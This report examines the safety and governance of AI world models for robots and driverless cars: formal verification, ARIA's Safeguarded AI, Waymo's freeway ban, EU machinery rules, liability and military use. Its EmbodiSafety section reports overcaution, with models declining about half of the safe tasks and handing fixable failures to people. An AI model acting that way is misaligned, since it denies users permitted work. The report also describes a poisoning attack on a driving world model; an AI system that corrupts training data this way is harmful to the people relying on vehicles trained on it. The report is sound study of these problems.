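| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logic with learned components that recognize concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
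| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Video generators such as Genie 4 and Cosmos 3 have the most impressive output, but they would presumably count as level 1 world models, which are among the least suitable for proofs.

A system can combine world models of different grades, such as a rigorous model of a sensor and a looser one of people. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe under all of them. For example, suppose a child might run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and a robot arm takes half a second to stop. The child can cover 1.5 metres in that time, so the arm has to start braking while the child is still at least 1.5 metres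 outside the arm's reach. The proof doesn't require predicting what the child will do, but in a small kitchen the robot could hardly move while the child was there.

Dalrymple and colleagues' example for driverless cars is fairly detailed, with a ranked set of rules, monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a simpler specification. Their household robot example mostly restates the goal. It requires "no harm" to people without defining harm, which is the difficult part.

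### Can anyone model a kitchen well enough?

Critics can object that the physical world is too complex to model accurately enough for a useful proof. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a machine that is proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

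(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose each prediction covers a tenth of a second, so an hour contains 36,000 steps. A 99.9% guarantee for that hour requires ε to be at most about one in 36 million. Confirming this error rate experimentally would take about 3,000 hours of real operation without a relevant error (at 95% confidence, if errors are independent). Establishing the same limit on the robot directly, without a proof, would take just as much testing.

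The formula is conservative, since many model errors do no harm. A validated world model could also support proofs for several policies, whereas a direct test of one policy applies only to that policy. But the model's error rate would have to hold in whatever situations each new policy creates. Including uncertainty avoids overstating the guarantee, but may make it too weak to be useful.

Their second reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues that capable agents contain a recoverable world model gives this some support. But a household robot can hurt someone through incompetence, without any elaborate plan. A model accurate enough for one plan may also be wrong about that plan's side effects, or too complex for anyone to audit.

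The third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because an engineer can check a written assumption that floors are dry. But a trial in a real kitchen includes wet floors even if nobody thought of them, so a developer has good reason to use both a world model and real trials.

Newer work tries to make learned models easier to analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods for measuring the error between the two. It is a research proposal and doesn't yet show that the approach works in a real setting such as a kitchen.

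### Specifying harm

Even an accurate world model doesn't define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague term with disputed edge cases. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, such as a limit on contact force, but a strong planner may satisfy the substitute and still hurt someone. For example, a robot could obey a force limit and leave a boiling kettle within a child's reach.

The proposal includes one useful safeguard against this, which is that a machine must be able to satisfy the specification completely and then gain nothing by pushing the safety measure further. A reward without an upper limit always gives it a reason to do more. But the planner is still optimized to finish its task quickly, so it may choose plans that only just meet the specification, and those are the plans for which a small mistake in the definition matters most.

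Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the machine should do. AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two versions conflict. The behaviour of a whole system can also be easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can precisely define a collision between a car and a pedestrian, even though they can't formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

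### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to test these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

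In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI for the job. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million from this work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

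ARIA later made cybersecurity the main application and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Robotics in human environments appears only in a list of possible applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

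Proofs about physical machines may still be possible despite these changes. Software is an easier place to start because its rules are explicit and developers get results quickly. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That result shows that proofs can protect the software inside a physical machine, but not that anyone can prove how the helicopter will behave in a storm. The Safeguarded AI programme is now unlikely to settle such questions before it ends.

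### Watching an imagined future

Even without a proof, a person might inspect a machine's predictions before it acts. If a robot's predicted video shows a cup tipping towards a child, anyone can see the problem, though a small error in friction is much harder to spot.

DreamZero's clips are also short, at 1.6 seconds, so someone watching one at normal speed would finish about when the robot completed the movements. A second program could watch faster, but it would need its own way to recognize danger.

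A planner that uses latent codes doesn't produce images, so a person would need a decoder to see its plan. The decoder may omit something in the code or add a plausible detail that isn't there. Sometimes the code itself lacks the information a person needs. H-JEPA's higher-level codes, for example, lost much of the detail of the simulated robot's legs, so no decoder could reliably show whether a leg would hit a wall. For a narrow question, such as how close a cup is to the table's edge, a small probe that estimates the distance may be more useful than a full picture.

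Inspection also depends on whether the predicted video matches what the robot does. The evidence for DreamZero is limited but fairly encouraging. Most of its failures began in the predicted video, so a viewer could have anticipated many of them. A safety case would need more evidence, including how often the video and the robot's movement disagree across all actions, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

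A match would still not show why the robot acted as it did. The policy that Tang and colleagues tested relied on the order of events and mostly ignored the exact image. So if the video includes a child's hand near the cup, a viewer can't assume that the hand influenced the robot's movement.

Efforts to make robots faster may leave less to inspect. ZERITH V2.5 can act without finishing the video it generates, and a policy trained on Dreamer's imagined rollouts may predict nothing when it acts. In both cases a world model helped produce the behaviour, but the user has no predicted future to watch.

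### Recognizing danger and responding to it

A person or a machine also has to recognize danger in a real or imagined scene. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can do this. It didn't test world models, but its results matter for any guardrail that relies on a vision-language model to interpret the word "harm".

The benchmark, from November 2026, has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. The model has to choose one of six responses, the last two of which apply only to sequences:

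| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Slice a cucumber on a clear board |
| Refuse | The goal is harmful | Throw a cup at someone |
| Clarify | Necessary information is missing | "Bring my cup", with two cups on the table |
| Constrain | The task needs precautions | Carry coffee past a laptop |
| Recover | The robot can fix a harmless failure | Pick up an empty cup that has tipped over |
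| Escalate | A person needs to step in | A steriliser door stays locked after several attempts |

The cucumber and steriliser examples come from the benchmark, and the others are illustrations.

To pass, a model must choose the right response, identify any risk, and propose a workable next step. GPT-5 grades the risk and next-step answers, and it agreed with human experts about 93% of the time. The grading is lenient on lists of precautions, which pass if they cover at least half of those in the reference answer.

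Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the 16 reference models, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. The table shows how many answers remained correct after each check:

| Model and task | Right response | Also the right risk | Also a workable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, single images | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single images | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% |
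| GPT-6 Astra, sequences | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% |

Excessive caution was a common error. Opus 5.5 failed to proceed with 49.2% of the safe tasks in single images and 42.1% of those in sequences. Experts rarely accepted any other response to these tasks, so ambiguous questions don't explain the errors. Opus 5.5 made the opposite error much less often. When a case called for a refusal, a question, precautions or a person's help, it went ahead 4.6% of the time in single images and 3.4% in sequences.

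Models also sometimes recognized dangers without handling them properly. When GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the risk in sequences that called for precautions, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time, compared with 20.2% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also handed to a person 22.2% of the failures that the robot could have fixed itself.

Google DeepMind's 2025 ASIMOV benchmarks are an earlier approach to the same problem. Cui and colleagues say they test whether models follow safety rules and perceive danger. They argue that existing safety tests mostly focus on narrower judgements, such as whether to accept or refuse a task. A test of that decision alone would give Opus 5.5 full marks, because it never chose to proceed with a harmful request in EmbodiSafety, yet it handled little more than half of that benchmark's tasks correctly.

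EmbodiSafety is also limited by its use of artificial scenes, which were made with the video generator Seedance 2.5 because many of the hazards would be unsafe to stage. Experts reviewed the examples, but no robot carried out the answers. The wording of some tasks also gives a lot away. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on the single-image tasks without the images and 50.3% with them.

Training on 40,000 similar examples helped smaller models but also made them too cautious. One four-billion-parameter model improved from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences, and it stopped accepting harmful requests. But it also handed 55.6% of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7.1%, and restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks in sequences.

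## Who can supervise, stop and answer for such machines?

When a robot hands a problem to a person, that person needs time to understand it and respond, and a moving machine may not leave enough. If a car is travelling at speed v and its supervisor takes t seconds to react, it stops after a distance of:

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

The second term is the braking distance, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car travels 45 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, then another 66 metres while braking on a dry road with μ at 0.7. If the supervisor works remotely and the video arrives half a second late, the car travels 15 metres more, for a total of 126. A remote supervisor could help such a car choose a route, but couldn't stop it hitting something that appears 100 metres ahead.

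### What each safeguard can catch

*Remote assistance* works best when a machine can detect that it is in difficulty and can safely wait. Waymo's support staff can step in when its cars meet problems, but a car that misidentifies a closed lane as open detects no problem to report. Staff time is also limited. If one operator looks after ten robots, and each needs five minutes of help six times in an eight-hour shift, the operator is busy for five of the eight hours and robots will often have to queue.

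*Speed and force limits* work regardless of what the policy predicts. A moving arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², so an arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms carries 2.5 joules at one metre per second and about 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. The limits make collisions gentler, but a robot that obeys them can still pour coffee on someone.

An *independent safety controller* is a separate and usually simpler system that can slow or stop the machine, for example when a laser scanner detects a person nearby. It is less useful if it shares a sensor with the policy that controls the machine. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a pallet blocking the camera view that both the policy and the safety layer use. If the two systems each miss a person once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both miss the same person about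 once in a million times. If they rely on the same camera, both may miss the person close to once in 1,000 times.

An *emergency stop* lets a bystander intervene without understanding the fault. The international standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, allows two kinds: one cuts the power at once, and the other brings the machine to a controlled halt first. Either suits an arm bolted to a bench, if the arm has brakes to hold it up. A walking robot may fall if it loses power while standing. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than 200 times the energy of the moving arm. Such a robot has to sit or kneel before the power is cut, which takes time and requires working balance software.

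ISO, the international standards body, has a draft standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, so it would not settle what a walking robot should do in someone's home.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Separately, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban remains until Waymo shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles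 and other hazards.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV imposed the ban by changing Waymo's permit. The order covers only California, but Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

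This was the second suspension of the year. Similar incidents in May had led to the first, and in June Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its vehicles drove into freeway work zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes some of them passing ramp-closure signs. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents.

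Waymo then issued two more recalls, which apparently cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had already fixed in software. The other was for closed lanes, which Waymo had no software fix for, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

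The case shows how a fault in shared software differs from one driver's mistake, although, like Waymo's injury record, it isn't evidence about world models in particular. A single update can fix or introduce a fault in thousands of cars at once. Waymo's low injury rate is consistent with the DMV's finding, because a fault that appears only where a lane is closed may have little effect on an average over millions of miles.

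California could act within a week of the Burlingame incident because Waymo needs a permit. Household robots have no comparable permit for an agency to restrict.

### Rules written for finished machines

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so the federal government usually acts through recalls after a defect appears. States control much of the rest. The California Public Utilities Commission sets the conditions for charging passengers in driverless cars, and it approved a Waymo filing in August (CPUC, 2026). New California DMV rules set standards for remote operations staff and broaden data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News.

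Under the same rules, emergency officials can direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports. That is fast enough to clear the streets around a fire but too slow to prevent a collision, since a car at 30 metres a second covers 3.6 kilometres in two minutes.

In the European Union, most robots count as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive that had gaps in the products it covered. A robot that uses AI for a safety function would also have had to meet the technical requirements of the AI Act. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed this to avoid overlap. The European Commission now has to write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

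The table combines dates from *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, and from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, start to apply |
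| 2 August 2028 | The same rules start to apply to AI in some other regulated products, and the Commission's deadline for machinery falls |

For up to 18 months, manufacturers may sell robots under the new Machinery Regulation before its detailed AI requirements exist. In the meantime, the general health and safety requirements still apply, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act. The online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over, including human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

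These rules are still largely written for machines that don't change after the manufacturer has assessed them. According to a European Parliament summary, the categories that need an outside assessor include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Suppose a robot's learned policy chooses its movements while a conventional controller prevents collisions. On a plain reading, the policy might not need outside assessment because it isn't the safety component, even though it determines whether the robot leaves a boiling kettle within a child's reach. If the manufacturer freezes the policy before sale, it may not count as self-evolving either, even though the manufacturer can replace it overnight.

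Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who later makes a "substantial modification" to a machine has to assess the risks (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The definition includes digital changes, but only those the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A monthly software update is planned, even if nobody knows how the new network will handle a wet mug. The manufacturer's original assessment is supposed to cover foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine, but retraining can change behaviour in situations the engineers weren't trying to alter.

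Stanford Law School recommends regression testing, renewed validation and a documented decision after every material change. This is sensible, but if every weekly update needed another 3,000 clean trials at OpenVLA's pace, testing would take more than 6,000 hours of human work a year. Developers will therefore want to reuse some evidence from earlier versions, which is hard. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of its recorded miles were driven by cars that may differ from today's.

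### Who pays for the spilled coffee?

Suppose a care home's robot drops a mug of hot coffee on a resident. One company supplied a world model that underestimated how easily wet mugs slip. A second company trained the robot's policy in that model, a third built a hand without force sensors, and a fourth assembled the system. The care home then used the robot in a wet kitchen where nobody had tested it.

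Zhang and colleagues argue that a learned world model changes what responsibility depends on but doesn't remove it. A court might ask whether the care home used the robot outside the tested setting, whether staff had enough information to override it, and whether the hardware maker chose sensors that the model could not handle. Stanford Law School wants the companies to agree on their duties in a contract before deployment, including who keeps evidence, who gives notice of updates and who can suspend operation. It also wants the organization that deploys the robot to understand the complete product well enough to judge its risks. A large warehouse operator might be able to do that, but a care home is unlikely to be able to audit a world model.

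Product liability law can help by letting an injured person claim from the manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers defects from updates under the manufacturer's control. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. It is less clear how the directive would treat a world model used only to train the robot's policy, because the robot contains the policy but may contain no part of the world model.

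Any claim also needs evidence. Zhang and colleagues propose a time-stamped record of what the machine perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took. Stanford Law School would add the software versions, the safety layer's decision and any human intervention, and also record near misses. With a JEPA, the inferred state is only a latent code, and Tran warns that when such a system fails, there may be nothing to examine except the result. To replay the decision, investigators would need copies of the exact encoder and predictor, and of the simulator if the policy learned in one.

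### Safeguards for the setting, not the model

The Stanford brief, from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), recommends three priorities for governments: broad access to data and computing power, safeguards in proportion to the possible harm, and enough public expertise to evaluate these systems independently. The second priority has four parts:

- The US standards agency NIST should develop shared tests, while agencies for particular sectors define the conditions of use and field trials continue.
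- Someone other than the developer should run the evaluation and choose the test conditions.
- Developers should delete raw sensor data that they no longer need once they have validated a simulator.
- Machines should keep the record of perception and action described above.

Zhang and colleagues advise basing safeguards on the setting of use rather than the class of model. The same video generator might produce concept art in an office and help a robot plan its movements in a hospital, but only the hospital use needs strict field trials. Rules tied to a class would also become outdated, since developers are already merging renderers, simulators and planners into single systems. Evaluators can still use the classes to choose tests. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview with three of the brief's authors, Fei-Fei Li says governance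 requirements depend on what a system does, and Russell Wald wants more rigorous evaluation the closer a system comes to physical action.

Amy Zegart adds in the interview that every government purchase should require independent testing, access to the simulation environment and real-world validation. This could work without new legislation on world models, but it would affect only companies that want to sell to governments.

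The brief discloses that HAI has received money from NVIDIA and Google, and that Li runs World Labs. Public data and computing power would benefit universities and start-ups, including the authors' own. The advice on independent testing is less open to suspicion of self-interest, because it would make developers' work harder.

### Who holds the data?

Companies have to operate machines to collect action data. Zhang and colleagues expect this to favour companies that already have large fleets, because each deployment produces data that can improve the next model. A public agency may also depend on a vendor's simulator to test that vendor's product, since nobody else knows enough about the product's sensors and faults.

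Some of the resources for building these models are openly available. NVIDIA released the code and parameters of Cosmos 3, and academic groups can train on the public DROID recordings. But a model's parameters do not include the data used to train it. GR00T 2 used several hundred times as many hours of robot recordings as V-JEPA 2 took from DROID.

Acquisitions could concentrate control further. World Labs, which develops world models, is joining AMD, which makes chips to run them. The deal is only weak evidence about control of action data, though, because World Labs is known for generating 3D scenes, not for running robots.

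Tran describes a similar concern between countries. In March 2026 a US congressional commission warned that American export controls restrict chips and computing but do not cover the industrial data that China gains by using AI in its factories. A 2025 Chinese roadmap for embodied AI also made world models a priority. However, more data is not always useful, since recordings from one factory's machines may transfer poorly to a household robot.

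Data collection also raises privacy problems. A household robot's cameras and microphones could reveal when people sleep, who visits and whether someone is ill, even if nobody labelled the recordings. Zhang and colleagues point out that simulation could reduce the need for repeated filming, but they also propose an incident record, and reconstructing an accident may require footage from inside the home. As a compromise, the robot could overwrite its recordings every few minutes and save them only after a collision, an emergency stop or a near miss.

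### Military use

A world model that can guide an aid vehicle through rubble could also guide a weapon through a city. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tran identifies drones as one likely use. When jamming blocks GPS, older attack drones estimate their position from their own motion, so a 1% error in distance puts them a kilometre off course after 100 kilometres. Newer ones try to match camera images to the terrain. A world model could combine data from the drone's sensors into a fuller picture of its surroundings and let it navigate without an outside signal.

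Tran also suggests that world models could help less capable states develop advanced weapons with fewer physical tests. This looks more distant, because video models that still get free fall wrong are a poor basis for designing a hypersonic missile, and Tran accepts that weapons would still need real tests. A third concern is that models trained on industrial data could help attackers work out how to cause a particular physical effect at a power station or factory, though the attackers would still need to learn about their specific target.

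World models can also be attacked. Tran describes a February 2026 study in which researchers altered the spatial inputs of a generative model for driving. They made vehicles appear or disappear and shifted lanes, succeeding in up to 55% of cases, while the videos still looked normal. Training on the corrupted videos made a driving system's planning about 20% worse. A person watching them might notice nothing, so developers would need to check where their data came from as well as how it looks.

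The Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems requires trials under hostile conditions, but Tran finds that it doesn't address whether the simulated world used for training is trustworthy. Supervision is also harder in war, because jamming can cut a machine's link to its operator. Zhang and colleagues write that armed forces keep it secret when their machines hand decisions to people. Each side may therefore mistake a machine's own manoeuvre for one that a person ordered, which could escalate a crisis.

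### The case against special rules

One objection to a law on world models is that nobody agrees on what they are. A vision-language-action model can move a robot arm towards a child without an explicit world model, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that a sufficiently capable one would contain a world model implicitly. A narrow definition would let a developer avoid the law by changing the architecture, while a broad one would cover video games and design software that can't hurt anyone.

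Existing law already covers many of the harms. California took Waymo off its freeways without needing a theory of world models, and regulators of aircraft and medical devices can likewise judge the finished product. The EU has just moved its AI requirements for machinery into the sector's own law because two overlapping regimes would have burdened manufacturers. Extra paperwork also tends to be hardest on small companies, which could strengthen the firms that already hold the most data. Zhang and colleagues themselves call a rigid rulebook "premature and ill-conceived".

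Existing regimes have a gap when the evidence that a machine is safe comes from a learned simulator, because one error in the simulator can affect many products. Tran argues that if testing before deployment works less well for these systems, regulation may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability. Waymo's recalls show that these tools can work, but they start only after something has gone wrong. The failure involving a closed lane caused no injuries, but a robot carrying boiling water might injure someone the first time it fails.

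Regulators could narrow the gap without a law on world models. Under each existing regime, they could require anyone who submits simulated results to show, with real trials, how well the simulator predicts the failures that matter in that setting. The same requirement would apply to a hand-written physics engine, so nobody would have to decide whether a product contains a world model.
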